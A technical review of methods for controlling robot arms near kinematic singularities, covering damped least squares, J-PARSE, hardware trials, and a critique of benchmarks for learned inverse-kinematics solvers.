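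Suppose the same two-link arm, with 1 m links, is commanded to move its hand outward at 0.1 m/s. With the elbow at 1 degree, damping of 0.1 cuts the elbow speed from 11.5 to 0.07 rad/s and the hand moves at 0.6% of the commanded speed, which is a reasonable trade-off. At 10 degrees, the exact inverse needs only 1.15 rad/s, well within a 3 rad/s motor limit, but the same damping still limits the hand to 38% of the commanded speed. Even at 90 degrees, the hand moves 2.5% slower than commanded.

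### Damping that varies with posture

The obvious improvement is to damp only near trouble. Deo and Walker (1995), in *Overview of Damped Least-Squares Methods for Inverse Kinematics of Robot Manipulators*, collect half a dozen rules for doing so. Nakamura's uses the manipulability *m*. In the notation above,

λ = λ₀ (1 − m/m₀) when m < m₀, and λ = 0 otherwise

If λ₀ is 0.1 and damping begins at an elbow angle of 10 degrees, the two-link arm follows commands exactly until the elbow angle falls below 10 degrees. Its elbow speed peaks at about 1.3 rad/s near 8 degrees and drops to 0.09 rad/s at 1 degree. Other rules adjust λ according to how fast manipulability is changing or how far the hand is from its target.

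Deo and Walker criticize rules like this because the constants m₀ and λ₀ differ from arm to arm, with no clear procedure for choosing them, and because most of the rules set the damping from the arm's posture alone, not from the commanded motion. A stretched arm is therefore damped even when its hand has to move sideways, which requires no damping. The resulting loss of speed depends on the other singular values. With λ = 0.1, the two-link arm loses only 0.2% of its sideways speed, but motion in a direction with a singular value of 0.3 loses 10%. A refinement from 1988 removes much of this unnecessary loss by putting most of the damping on the weakest direction.

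### Trials on an ABB arm

Most of the early evidence came from simulations. Chiaverini, Siciliano and Egeland (1994), in *Review of the Damped Least-Squares Inverse Kinematics*, put the method on an ABB IRb 2000, a six-joint industrial arm. Their rule works from the smallest singular value σ instead of manipulability:

λ² = λ_max² (1 − (σ/ε)²) when σ < ε, and λ = 0 otherwise

with both ε and λ_max at 0.04. A 25 MHz processor read the joint angles every 12 milliseconds and sent small joint movements to ABB's own motor controllers. End stops keep this arm out of its elbow singularity, so the trials went through the wrist and shoulder kinds.

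In the first trial, the hand had to follow a straight line 66 cm long at about 0.5 m/s, through a wrist singularity. Joint speeds peaked at about 2 rad/s, which the motors could manage, but the hand finished 5.5 cm from its goal and 0.06 rad (about 3 degrees) off in orientation. Many jobs, such as spray painting and spot welding, can tolerate some rotation about the tool's axis far better than a 5 cm miss. The researchers therefore multiplied the hand velocity by a weighting matrix that gives lower priority to the rotation the wrist cannot produce. This reduced the position error to 2.5 mm but doubled the orientation error to 0.12 rad.

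A program can also feed the hand's accumulated error back into the command, so that the hand catches up afterwards. Chiaverini and colleagues switched this correction off inside the singular region because it could drive joints into their end stops there. The error converged to zero once the arm left the region, but the feedback brought back part of the speed problem that the damping had removed. Without weighting, joints 4 and 6 saturated at 5 rad/s for about a fifth of a second, and the catch-up left both half a turn away from where they would otherwise have been. With weighting, the peak speed stayed below 5 rad/s.

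The second trial took the hand near both a shoulder and a wrist singularity within one second. It exposed a failure in detecting singularities, not in the damping. To save time, the program tracked an estimate of the smallest singular value instead of computing all of them in each cycle. When the two smallest values changed places, the estimate kept following the one that was no longer the smallest. The program missed the wrist singularity, and joint 1 saturated at 2 rad/s. When the program tracked the two smallest values, it detected the crossing, and peak speeds stayed below 1.2 rad/s. The hand finished 3 cm and 0.015 rad from its goal.

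The tests covered only one arm on two short paths, but they used industrial hardware at working speed, and the researchers say that their simulations closely matched its behaviour. Damping kept the speeds feasible whenever the program had a correct estimate of the singular value and did not correct too strongly for the lost motion. It also left errors of several centimetres.

### Damping each direction by its difficulty

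In *Selectively Damped Least Squares for Inverse Kinematics*, Buss and Kim (2004) wanted to eliminate the damping constant. Their method measures how much the joints work against one another. With the elbow of the two-link arm at 1 degree, moving the hand outward by 1 m would, by linear extrapolation, take 115 rad of elbow rotation and 57 rad of shoulder rotation in the opposite direction. Each rotation alone would move the hand about 115 m sideways, but these sideways motions cancel, so the joints produce 229 m of motion for 1 m of progress.

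Selective damping computes this ratio for every principal direction and divides a maximum step, typically 45 degrees, by it to set a limit for that direction. Here the ratio for the outward direction is 229, so motion in that direction may turn no joint more than 0.2 degrees in one step. If the exact step is within the limit, the method takes it undamped. The sideways direction has little or no cancellation, so its limit stays close to 45 degrees. Unlike most of the rules above, this one depends on the target's position as well as the posture.

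Buss and Kim tested selective damping on simulated branching figures with several hands, as in computer animation, without joint limits. Over 10,000 trials with fixed targets, it needed an average of 54 steps to get within 0.0001 units of its final accuracy when the targets were reachable, compared with 635 for ordinary damping. When the targets were out of reach, a modified version of ordinary damping did best in 6,097 of roughly 7,000 trials, and selective damping did best in 940. The modified version pulled distant targets closer before each step, so the hand was never directed to move far at once. Selective damping also took longer per step, at 120 microseconds compared with 18.5 for ordinary damping.

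Colomé and Torras compared solvers on a model of the WAM, a seven-joint arm, with 1,000 random pairs of start and goal.

| Method | Goals reached | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 100% | 12.2 |
| Constant damping, λ = 0.005 | 100% | 11.6 |
| Selective damping | 98.4% | 43.5 |
| Jacobian transpose | 40.7% | 148.7 |

The Jacobian transpose method skips the inversion and multiplies the error by Jᵀ. Selective damping missed a few goals because it ran out of steps. The undamped pseudoinverse's perfect score is a reason to doubt the whole measure. Colomé and Torras explain that near a singular configuration the pseudoinverse takes huge steps, which work like random restarts until the arm lands in a convenient configuration. This is harmless for a solver that only has to return a set of joint angles, but a physical arm would have to carry out every one of those steps.

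Joint limits changed the results more than singular configurations did. In a second set of 1,000 trials, three standard methods of steering joints away from their end stops found solutions within the limits in 35%, 45% and 85% of cases. A scheme that gave the limits first priority and combined selective damping with a floor on the singular values did so in 98.3%.

### Hard limits

Damping controls joint speed indirectly. Deo and Walker instead set an explicit limit, minimising the tracking error |v − Jω| subject to |ω| ≤ Ω, where Ω is the highest overall joint speed allowed. If the pseudoinverse solution meets this limit, it is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the damped solution whose damping factor λ is just large enough to bring |ω| down to Ω. Only one value of λ does this, because joint speed always falls as damping rises. Newton's method finds it in two or three steps when applied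 to 1/|ω|, which is nearly linear in λ².

In simulations, a three-link arm traced a rectangle from a nearly singular start, and a PUMA arm moved away from a shoulder singularity along the lost direction. The pseudoinverse produced large spikes in joint speed in both cases. The constrained solution stayed under its cap throughout but deviated somewhat from the path. An engineer has to supply only one number, Ω, which comes from the motors.

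This method moves the hand as fast as the arm's geometry allows. If the joints can turn at up to 10 rad/s, the speed limit σΩ for a direction with a singular value of 0.01 is 0.1 m/s, which is 10% of a commanded 1 m/s. The constrained solution reaches that limit, whereas damping of 0.1 reaches 1% of the commanded speed and leaves the motors almost idle.

The drawback is that the elbow can oscillate at the singular configuration. Suppose the two-link arm reaches for a target more than 2 m away. With the elbow bent slightly to the left, the constrained solution straightens it at full speed. One control cycle later the elbow has overshot to the right, and the solution drives it back just as fast. With a 3 rad/s cap and a 10-millisecond cycle, the elbow would rattle by a degree or two while the hand hardly moved. Damping avoids this because its gain fades to zero as the elbow straightens, which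 makes the passage through σ = 0 smooth. A speed cap alone therefore does not replace damping.

An optimiser can also hold the arm away from σ = 0 altogether. Guptasarma and colleagues trace the idea of writing avoidance as a constraint to work from 2009. One common form puts a floor m₀ under manipulability and requires

dm/dt ≥ −α (m − m₀)

so that *m* may fall quickly when it is far above the floor, and not at all once it gets there. The left side is linear in the joint speeds. Together with a speed limit on each joint, it makes a quadratic programme, a kind of problem that standard software solves within a control cycle. (Safety filters for learned controllers use the same inequality under the name of control barrier function.) For the two-link arm, a floor of 0.17 amounts to an end stop at an elbow angle of 10 degrees. The elbow can then never pass through straight, so the arm cannot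 use that route to change posture.

### Treating the arm as redundant

All the methods described so far command zero speed along the lost direction when the arm is exactly singular. In *Manipulator Control at Kinematic Singularities* (1995), Chang and Khatib kept control there by commanding torques instead of speeds.

Their controller first identifies the lost direction and deletes the corresponding row from the Jacobian. For the straight two-link arm, this leaves one row, [2 1], for sideways motion. The arm now has two joints for a one-dimensional task, so the joints can turn without giving the hand any sideways velocity. This happens when the shoulder turns at 1 rad/s and the elbow turns at 2 rad/s the other way. This is the unfolding motion from Tedrake's course, which at full stretch gives the hand an inward acceleration but no velocity.

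The controller uses forces to steer the hand in the directions it can still control, and torques on the arm's spare motion to handle the direction it has lost. The calculation has to include the arm's inertia so that the two don't disturb each other. In a simulated three-link arm, spare motion computed with the ordinary pseudoinverse moved the hand, while spare motion computed with a version that included inertia left it still.

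Chang and Khatib then separate singular configurations by what the spare motion does. At an elbow singularity it moves the hand along the lost direction, so a controller can drive the arm into the straight posture and out again, and choose which way the elbow bends as it leaves. At a wrist or shoulder singularity, the spare motion only turns the lost direction. The controller then has to rotate the lost direction out of the way before it moves the hand. (The folded and straight postures of Mamunuzzaman and Mareczek's planar arm show the same split.)

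On a real PUMA 560, the controller moved the hand out of an elbow and a wrist singularity at the same time in one run. In another, it turned the hand by 45 degrees about an axis that had been unavailable at the start. These demonstrations used only one arm and did not compare the method with another controller. Guptasarma and colleagues note that the method requires an analysis of each arm's singular configurations and an accurate model of the masses of the arm and its load, which engineers often don't have.

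### J-PARSE

J-PARSE goes back to speed commands and aims for a method with one understandable setting. That setting, γ, fixes a threshold *b* = γσ_max, where σ_max is the largest singular value in the present posture. In each cycle the algorithm

1. computes the singular values and directions of the Jacobian;
2. builds a substitute, the "safety Jacobian", in which every singular value below *b* becomes *b*;
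3. keeps the command unchanged in directions at or above the threshold, and multiplies it by σ/b in directions below;
4. applies the inverse of the safety Jacobian.

Below the threshold, step 3 contributes a factor σ/b and step 4 a factor 1/b, so

g(σ) = 1/σ when σ ≥ b, and g(σ) = σ/b² when σ < b

The two branches meet at σ = b. The table compares this gain with the others for a one-unit command along the weakest direction. Each cell gives the joint speed, then the share of the commanded motion that the hand achieves.

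| Singular value | Plain inverse | Damping, λ = 0.1 | J-PARSE, b = 0.1 | Hard speed cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1; 100% | 0.99; 99% | 1; 100% | 1; 100% |
| 0.1 | 10; 100% | 5; 50% | 10; 100% | 10; 100% |
| 0.01 | 100; 100% | 0.99; 1% | 1; 1% | 10; 10% |

J-PARSE and constant damping differ in the middle row but are practically the same in the bottom row, because close to a singular configuration both gains are σ divided by the square of a constant. Unlike constant damping, J-PARSE is exact until the threshold, but its peak joint speed is twice as high.

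Compared with adaptive damping, the formula is less new than it looks. Chiaverini and colleagues set ε and λ_max to the same value, and with that choice the gain in the weakest direction becomes

σ / (σ² + ε² − σ²) = σ/ε²

which is the J-PARSE gain below its threshold. The ABB arm of 1994 was therefore already running something very close to J-PARSE. Two differences remain. The older rule damps all six directions a little whenever the weakest one is in trouble, while J-PARSE leaves the healthy ones alone. And the J-PARSE threshold scales with σ_max.

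The scaling makes γ easy to choose, because the overall joint speed cannot exceed the commanded hand speed divided by γσ_max. In a planar arm, σ_max is at least the length of the last link, because turning the last joint alone at 1 rad/s moves the hand at one link length per second. For the two-link arm, a γ of at least 0.033 keeps the overall joint speed within 3 rad/s when the commanded hand speed is 0.1 m/s.

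Guptasarma and colleagues also tested the algorithm with parts removed, in a simulation of the xArm7, a seven-joint arm. Using the safety Jacobian without the scaled command still required high joint speeds, because it divided the full command by the small number *b*. Dropping the weak directions completely kept the arm stable, but the arm never reached some of its targets.

### J-PARSE against damping

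One comparison uses a simulated two-link arm with 1 m links. The first target is 2.2 m away, beyond the arm's reach, so the arm stretches out straight. J-PARSE and adaptive damping can both do this smoothly, and the researchers tuned the adaptive damping until the two curves looked alike. They then started the arm almost straight, with an elbow angle of 10⁻¹⁰ rad, and set the hand's target to a point 1 m from the shoulder. J-PARSE brought the hand back without trouble. Adaptive damping, with the same settings as before, commanded a joint speed of about 8,000 rad/s.

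The damped controller could have commanded 8,000 rad/s only if its damping, λ, was below 0.00002 at that moment, which is practically no damping. Damping of λ caps the joint speed at 1/(2λ) times the commanded hand speed. In this test, the commanded hand speed is 0.1 per second times the distance to the target, and the hand is never more than 3 m from the target, so the commanded hand speed never exceeds 0.3 m/s. The researchers' table of settings leaves out the retuned values. With the adaptive settings it does list (λ₀ = 0.17, with thresholds on manipulability from 0.1 to 0.5), a commanded hand speed of 0.1 m/s could have produced a joint speed command of only about 2 rad/s.

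The result is good evidence that adaptive damping tuned by eye on one motion can be useless on another, but it is not evidence that adaptive damping fails as the robot leaves a singular configuration. A 2017 review that Guptasarma and colleagues cite supports the complaint about tuning, because none of the adaptive rules it compared behaved well for every robot and path.

The comparison on the simulated xArm7 tested J-PARSE against a controller with constant damping. The arm visited a series of targets, at least one of them out of reach. Low damping was unstable near singular configurations, and high damping left the hand permanently off target at ordinary ones, where J-PARSE settled accurately. With a fixed target, however, constant damping alone slows the hand but does not stop it from arriving. The permanent error more likely came from a second term in the controller, which uses the spare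 seventh joint to pull the arm towards a comfortable posture. Deo and Walker had already warned that when this term is computed with a damped inverse, the posture motion also disturbs the hand. The J-PARSE version avoided this by computing the term from the safety Jacobian. A fairer test would have given both controllers the same correction.

On the physical xArm7, with γ at 0.07, the hand visited the targets on a line, stretched towards the one it could not reach and came back. The highest recorded joint speed was 0.70 rad/s, against a recommended maximum of 3.14, and accelerations also stayed far below the manufacturer's limits. The command could not exceed 0.1 units, so the formula alone guarantees that its part of the joint speed stays under 1.43 rad/s. The posture term could add up to 0.6 rad/s in each joint. The run confirms that the algorithm works on hardware with real delays and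 friction. It doesn't show an advantage over damping, because only J-PARSE was tested on these targets. The controller ran at 50 Hz but readings were taken only ten times a second, so they could have missed a brief spike.

In two further tests, robot arms moved through interior singularities. A simulated PUMA 560 followed a target that moved slowly back and forth along a 60 cm line, which took the arm through a wrist singularity twice per cycle. A real seven-joint Kinova Gen3 followed a marker that a person held in front of its camera. In both tests, the hand lagged slightly behind the target and joint speeds stayed moderate. The Gen3 lagged less with a smaller γ. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with damping because they already considered it settled that well-tuned damping achieves comparable movement.

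### What the stability proof covers

Guptasarma and colleagues prove that J-PARSE is stable. The proof tracks a weighted square of the hand's pose error, a quantity *V* that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Each principal direction contributes to its rate of change

−(σ/b)² × (error component)² below the threshold, and −(error component)² above it

None of these terms can be positive, so the hand never gets farther from its target. If every singular value is above zero, *V* strictly decreases and the hand converges.

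Exactly at a singular configuration, one term is zero. If the two-link arm is perfectly straight and its target is directly inward, the commanded joint speed is zero and the arm stays there forever. The theorem still holds, because *V* is not increasing. Guptasarma and colleagues reply that computed singular values are never exactly zero, so a tiny motion starts the arm moving. That is right, but the escape can be slow. With γ at 0.1 and a steady inward command of 0.1 m/s, the elbow angle grows by a factor of 2.7 every 1.25 seconds. The arm needs about 28 seconds to leave the slowed region from 10⁻¹⁰ rad, and about 8 seconds from 0.001 rad. With γ at 0.03, leaving from 10⁻¹⁰ rad takes between 2 and 3 seconds.

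Arrival is also slow if the target lies exactly at full stretch, because the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/t instead of exponentially. With γ at 0.1 and a gain of 1 per second, closing the distance from 6 cm to 1 mm takes about a minute. A controller with no slowdown would need 4 seconds if its motors could keep up. Constant damping has the same weakness, because its gain has the same form near σ = 0.

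The guarantee also assumes that the hand's orientation is already close to the target's, and Guptasarma and colleagues warn that a large change of orientation in one command may cause rapid motion. A version for digital controllers, which act in discrete steps, requires kΔt ≤ 2 when all the gains equal *k*, where Δt is the time step. But this version ignores the second-order part of the hand's motion, which is the only motion an arm at full stretch has along the lost direction.

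The proof does not account for joint limits or collisions, and it assumes that something else has already found a clear route. It also does not cover the posture term for arms with spare joints, which the researchers leave to future work. The main physical test, on the seven-joint xArm7, used that term, so the theorem does not apply directly to the controller tested there.

### The case for plain damping

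Engineers who already use damped least squares have little reason to rush to replace it. It takes a few lines of code and requires solving one small matrix equation per cycle. In 1994 this took 466 arithmetic operations after the Jacobian was computed, few enough for a 25 MHz processor to run in real time. The formula guarantees a limit on joint speed, and its faults are well known. Motion is sluggish when the damping factor λ is high and jittery when it is low.

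The J-PARSE paper concedes that properly tuned damping performs as well as its own method. In one of its examples, the damped motion was also much smoother. Peak jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) was 0.002 rad/s³ with adaptive damping and 1.5 rad/s³ with J-PARSE, whose gain has a corner at the threshold. Buss and Kim similarly recommend ordinary damping with nearby targets over their own, more elaborate method when an engineer can choose the damping constant in advance.

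J-PARSE has an advantage when the user cannot tune the controller for every motion, as when a person drives the arm with a joystick. Its single setting is a ratio that means the same thing in every posture, whereas adaptive damping needs at least two constants that interact. The developers report that operators found it easy to use, but they leave a formal study for later, so it is still uncertain whether people find the resulting motion more natural.

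### The case for staying away

Most factories avoid singular configurations. They know the path in advance and need constant speed along it, which no method on this list can provide across a singular configuration. Avoiding the singularity at the edge of the workspace reduces reach very little. The two-link arm loses 7.6 mm of its 2 m reach if the elbow angle never goes below 10 degrees, and 7 cm if it never goes below 30.

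Even a better formula would not remove another reason to avoid singular configurations. Several postures meet at a singular configuration, so a small disturbance can decide which one the arm takes as it leaves, and the elbow may end up on the same side as a wall. Guptasarma and colleagues themselves call approaching a singular configuration "a poor decision" in practice unless a posture term biases the exit. Chang and Khatib's torque control can choose the side at an elbow singularity, but they still advise planning paths so that the hand does not need to move in the lost direction near the singularity.

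Most commercial controllers follow this approach. According to Guptasarma and colleagues, the xArm's own software stops the arm abruptly near a singular configuration, and MoveIt Servo, an open-source package, slows the hand until it stops. The Kinova Gen3's software lets the hand stray from the commanded direction by an amount the user cannot set. A 2017 research method also stops the arm short of the singular configuration. It damps motion towards that configuration and encourages motion away from it, which is meant to make the arm intuitive for a person to drive.

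Avoidance works less well when nobody knows the path beforehand. An operator watching the hand cannot easily foresee an interior singularity. Even at the edge of the workspace, the object to be picked up is sometimes in the last few centimetres of the robot's reach. In one of the J-PARSE trials, a person using a joystick tried to fetch a cup near the limit of the xArm7's reach. Under the manufacturer's controller, joint speeds rose sharply before the hand reached the cup, and the arm reported an error and cut the connection. With J-PARSE, the same arm picked up the cup and brought it back.

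## Benchmarks of learned inverse kinematics

Damped least squares uses a formula to convert a hand velocity into joint speeds. A learned solver usually takes a target hand pose and returns joint angles to reach it, often without computing a Jacobian. Researchers mostly test these networks offline by giving them many poses and calculating how far each answer would leave the hand from its target.

One such benchmark, published in April 2026, was meant to compare learned and classical solvers near singular configurations. The classical solvers did far better. But few targets were near a singular configuration, so the result is much stronger evidence about the solvers' precision than about how they handle singularities.

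### How the networks work

The simplest design gives one answer per pose. A network trained on random postures to minimise the error in joint angles averages incompatible answers, as on the two-link arm. One alternative is to penalise errors in the hand's position and orientation, which allows the network to converge on a single posture for each pose. *Inverse Kinematics for Neuro-Robotic Grasping with Humanoid Embodied Agents* (2024) does this in an updated version of the CycleIK solver.

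Ames, Morgan and Konidaris (2021), in *IKFlow*, wanted many answers per pose. They used a normalizing flow, a network that turns random numbers into joint angles through a chain of invertible layers. Each layer leaves one part of the list, x₁, unchanged. From x₁ and the wanted pose it computes a scale *s* and a shift *t* for the other part:

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s) + t

Anyone who knows x₁ can undo this step exactly, however complicated the calculation of *s* and *t* is. Training therefore runs the chain backwards from a known posture to find the random numbers that would have produced it, then adjusts the layers to make that posture more probable. The training data are very easy to generate, because forward kinematics gives the hand pose for any random posture.

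Training a flow can diverge when the set of solutions loses a dimension at some poses. Ames and colleagues found that this happened on several robots because some poses are reachable only with one joint at a fixed angle, such as its end stop. A singular configuration can have the same effect. For example, a planar three-link arm can reach most points in a continuous range of postures, but it can reach a point at full stretch in only one. To fix the problem, they add noise of a known size to the training postures, give the network that size as an input, and set the input to zero when the network is in use.

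*Generative Graphical Inverse Kinematics* (2022) introduces GGIK, a network that represents a robot arm as a graph of points. The links and the target determine some of the distances and positions, and the network predicts the rest. It also takes random numbers as input, which lets it produce different postures for the same target. Because the graph describes the arm, one trained model can work for several arms.

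Learned damping changes much less. The controller is still damped least squares, but a network sets the damping factor λ from the posture. *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, the survey that contains the April benchmark, recommends the form

λ = λ_min + log(1 + exp(g))

where *g* is the network's output. The second term is always positive, so the network can add damping but never remove the floor. With λ_min at 0.05, the joint speed stays below 10 rad/s per m/s of commanded hand speed even if the network outputs nonsense. This is a stronger guarantee than any of the other designs offers, but the benchmark did not include a solver of this kind.

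In the last design, a network's answer serves only as the starting guess for a classical solver, which corrects it step by step. Many developers of learned solvers expected their networks to be used this way. Ames and colleagues rank accuracy as the least important of their three requirements, after speed and coverage of the possible answers, because a numerical solver can refine the network's answer. *Euclidean Equivariant Models for Generative Graphical Inverse Kinematics* (2023) likewise notes that GGIK's answers may need local optimisation where tolerances are tight.

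### The 12-solver benchmark

Vishnu Rudrasamudram and Hariharasudan Malaichamee, who wrote the survey, compared 12 solvers on a model of the Franka Panda, a seven-joint research arm. A solver succeeded if it put the hand within 1 mm of a target position, in any orientation. They made 500 targets by choosing postures and computing the hand's position in each, so every target was reachable.

| Solver | Training examples | Success | Median time (ms) |
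|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | none | 100% | 0.35 |
| Damped least squares, λ = 0.05 | none | 100% | 0.16 |
| Adaptive damping | none | 100% | 0.21 |
| QuIK, second-order | none | 100% | 1.09 |
| QuIK, first-order | none | 100% | 0.09 |
| Plain network | 20,000 | 0% | 0.37 |
| CycleIK network | about 1 million | 0% | 4.26 |
| GGIK, 50 samples | 160,000 | 0% | 117.82 |
| IKFlow, 100 samples | 2.5 million | 58.6% | 33.45 |
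| Plain network, then damped least squares | 20,000 | 100% | 0.30 |
| CycleIK, then damped least squares | about 1 million | 98.6% | 4.31 |
| GGIK, then damped least squares | 160,000 | 100% | 119.03 |

QuIK is a classical solver that can also use the second derivatives of the hand's position. IKFlow followed by damped least squares also reached 100%, though this combination is not on the list of 12.

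A separate test varied where the targets came from. IKFlow succeeded on 63% of targets that resembled its training data and on 33% of those labelled near-singular. GGIK with damped least squares fell from 100% to 93% on the near-singular set. The plain network with damped least squares stayed at 100% on the near-singular set but fell to 97% on targets from an unfamiliar part of the workspace.

Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee conclude that pure learning "fails near singularities" and that the best solvers put learned parts inside a classical one.

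### How close the targets came to a singular configuration

The benchmark has bins for condition numbers up to and above 500, but the highest among its targets was about 58. On the two-link arm, that corresponds to an elbow bent by 5 degrees. Of the 500 targets, 324 had condition numbers below 5, 161 were between 5 and 20, and only 15 were above 20. A solver that fails on one in ten targets this hard would still have a 21% chance of solving all 15.

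The undamped pseudoinverse also scored 100%, as it did in the trials by Colomé and Torras, so neither test can show whether damping helps.

A second panel shows a sweep of the elbow through 300 positions, which measured how much joint speed each solver needed. The joint speed per unit of hand speed stayed below 1.03 for all of them. The two-link arm needs 1.6 rad/s per m/s to move its hand outward even with the elbow at 90 degrees, and 128 rad/s per m/s at 1 degree. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee acknowledge that their sweep never tested the solvers' speed limits.

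The targets labelled near-singular came from postures with joint 5 close to zero, which was meant to put the wrist near a singularity. A wrist singularity costs the hand only a direction of rotation, so a test that scores only position doesn't notice. It is also doubtful that the wrist came close. The angle between the axes of joints 5 and 7 depends only on joint 6, so turning joint 5 to zero does not line them up. (It would if the authors counted this joint from zero, but they call the elbow joint 4, which is its usual number.)

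Generating the targets from postures closer to singular would not have fixed this alone, because each target's condition number describes the posture that generated it, and the solver may return a different one. An arm with seven joints can reach a typical target, specified by three position coordinates, through a four-dimensional family of postures, most of them far from singular. But every posture that reaches a target at full stretch is singular.

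The paper acknowledges much of this. It restricts its claims to position, calls the results an optimistic bound, and proposes testing full pose and deeper singularities next.

### Why the networks failed

The plain network missed the 1 mm threshold everywhere. Its mean error was 7 mm where the condition number was below 5, and 15 mm where it was between 5 and 20. The increase may come from worse conditioning or from sparser training data in that part of the workspace. Either way, we can learn little about the hard targets from a solver that fails on the easiest ones.

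Averaging incompatible postures is probably not the cause either, because it usually produces much larger errors. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Body Inverse Kinematics with Graph Diffusion*, report a mean error of 497 mm for a plain network on the same arm, with the full pose as its target. An error of 10 mm looks more like a lack of precision. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee also attribute it to a lack of precision, because a network that answers in a single pass cannot correct its remaining error.

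GGIK's score of zero is equally unsurprising, since its best result over 100 Panda targets in the comparison by Huang and colleagues was still 2.28 mm off. IKFlow's published mean error on the Panda is 7.72 mm and 2.81 degrees, the worst of the ten robot configurations tested. Its 58.6% therefore presumably depends heavily on having 100 attempts per target.

IKFlow's fall from 63% to 33% is harder to dismiss. The position Jacobian stayed well conditioned, so the position task can't explain the fall. But IKFlow takes a full pose as input, so a true wrist singularity could affect its answer even when orientation isn't scored. Alternatively, IKFlow may have seen too few similar postures in training. It learned from joint angles spread evenly over their ranges, and only a small share of those postures had the particular joint near zero. Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee attribute the fall to too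 little training data from singular regions. Retraining IKFlow with more of these postures would show whether they are right.

The paper reports that the spread of IKFlow's answers shrinks from about 2.3 rad at condition numbers below 5 to about 0.4 rad above 100, while GGIK keeps a spread of 1.0 to 1.8 rad in every bin. However, the benchmark contains no targets with condition numbers above 100. The figures might come from another set of postures, but the paper doesn't describe one. Until someone does, the drop in IKFlow's spread is best treated as a hypothesis.

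The learned solvers also had very different amounts of training data. IKFlow trained on 125 times as many examples as the plain network and about 16 times as many as GGIK. The paper's justification is that people deploy these methods this way in practice. That is reasonable for someone choosing a solver today, but it means the ranking of the networks reflects their training data as well as their design.

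### What a good starting guess is worth

Damped least squares took an average of 3.4 iterations when it started from the plain network's guess, down from 11.1. The guesses were typically 7.4 mm from the target, and the solver recovered from one that was 207 mm away. Distance from the target was a poor predictor of failure, since the starting guesses behind CycleIK's failures were 5 to 40 mm off, all within the range of its successes.

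Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee accurately describe this as damped least squares rescuing the networks. There is little sign that the networks helped damped least squares. Without a network, it solved every target in 0.16 ms. With the plain network's guess it took 0.30 ms, because running the network took more time than the saved iterations would have. With CycleIK's guess it was 27 times slower and failed on seven targets that it could have solved alone.

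The case for using the network's starting guess is even weaker in a running control loop. If the hand moves at 0.1 m/s and the controller updates 100 times a second, the hand is already within about 1 mm of its next target. The arm's current posture is therefore a better starting guess than the network's, needs no extra computation, and has the elbow on the correct side.

Learned guesses are more useful when a planner needs many postures at once or when obstacles rule out most of them. Ames and colleagues found that TRAC-IK, a widely used numerical solver, took a fifth of its usual time when it started from IKFlow's answers, and that the combination was faster overall for seven or more solutions. *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* (Zhang, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2026) tested a two-armed mobile robot on 1,024 grasps in simulated homes. cuRobo, a numerical solver that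 runs on graphics processors, found a valid posture on 29% of its first attempts by itself and on 90.6% when it started from samples produced by the paper's learned network. The network had learned to propose postures that avoid the furniture, and when the researchers gave it the wrong room, its success with its own refinement step dropped from 80.9% to 20.7%.

The learned part of a solver can also be as small as a linear formula. *Real-Time Conformal-Seeded Hybrid Inverse Kinematics for Offset Redundant Manipulators* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that first finds candidate postures by exactly solving a simplified model of a seven-joint humanoid arm. A linear formula fitted to past runs then predicts which candidate will be easiest to refine, using features such as its distance from the joint limits and its manipulability. The solver reached the full pose on every reachable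 test target in less than 40 microseconds.

Good starting guesses can also be found without learning. *HJCD-IK* (2025) generates hundreds or thousands of rough postures by adjusting the joints one at a time from random starts, then refines the best with a Jacobian method. Any benchmark used to claim that a network provides better starting guesses should include a method like this for comparison.

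### Full-pose tests

Tests that score orientation as well as position could at least detect problems at the wrist. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 answers for each of 10,000 targets on a Franka FR3, a close relative of the Panda. Their network's raw answers were off by an average of 4.73 mm and 0.78 degrees, compared with 4.90 mm and 1.05 degrees for *IKDiffuser* (2025), a diffusion model. When cuRobo started from either network's answers, it got within 0.1 mm and 0.01 rad of the target about 98.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues report errors on the Panda of 3.47 mm and 0.87 degrees for their own method and 6.17 mm and 0.59 degrees for GGIK.

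These errors are very similar. Raw networks now come within a few millimetres of a full pose on average, which is close enough for a classical solver to finish. But neither group sorts its results by distance from a singular configuration, so the averages don't show how accurate the networks are near one. If near-singular postures are as common as the 5.6% found for the two-link arm, a set of 100 random postures, like the one Huang and colleagues use, would contain only five or six of them.

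A mean error can hide large errors on a few targets. In a test on a soft robot arm, *LOInK* had a mean position error of 0.44 mm over 2,000 targets but a worst case of 35 mm, about 80 times as large. IKFlow's mean was 1.42 mm and its worst case was 44 mm. These figures don't show whether the targets with the largest errors were near-singular.

### Near-singular paths on a physical arm

*MimicIK* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a network on continuous movements rather than isolated targets. The network learned from recordings of people driving a six-joint AIRBOT arm by remote control, including about 400 in which the operator freed the arm from a singular configuration. It receives the current joint angles and the desired pose, and outputs a change in joint angles 20 times a second. The researchers tested it first on ordinary recordings it had not seen, then on three long paths, 21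 minutes in total, chosen to pass through near-singular postures.

Accuracy on the ordinary recordings poorly predicted behavior near singular configurations. A plain network had a mean error of 4.53 mm on the ordinary recordings, slightly better than MimicIK's 4.65 mm. On the near-singular paths, every trained copy of the plain network failed within about 330 steps, or 17 seconds, and output NaN ("not a number") values. Pinocchio, a classical software library, had an error of 0.005 mm on the ordinary recordings, but near a singular configuration it commanded a joint movement of 243.6 rad in a single 50 ms step. MimicIK's largest step was 0.12 rad.

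The comparison with classical control is less fair than it looks. Yang and colleagues describe the Pinocchio solver as an unconstrained pseudoinverse, a classical method that engineers have known since the 1980s not to use here. If the hand moves 5 mm per step, a single damped update with λ = 0.05 can move the joints by at most 0.05 rad overall. One of the other baselines, PyBullet, does use damping, and Yang and colleagues report that it also got stuck and sometimes flipped the wrist. However, they don't report its joint movements or indicate that they tuned the damping or capped the speed.

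They also leave out the price MimicIK paid. The researchers say that their network relaxes its tracking near singular configurations, as human operators do. For the near-singular paths, however, the results table records only that it stayed "bounded", not how far the hand strayed. (The table's separate "spike rate" is no help, because in every row it equals 100% minus the share of answers within 10 mm.)

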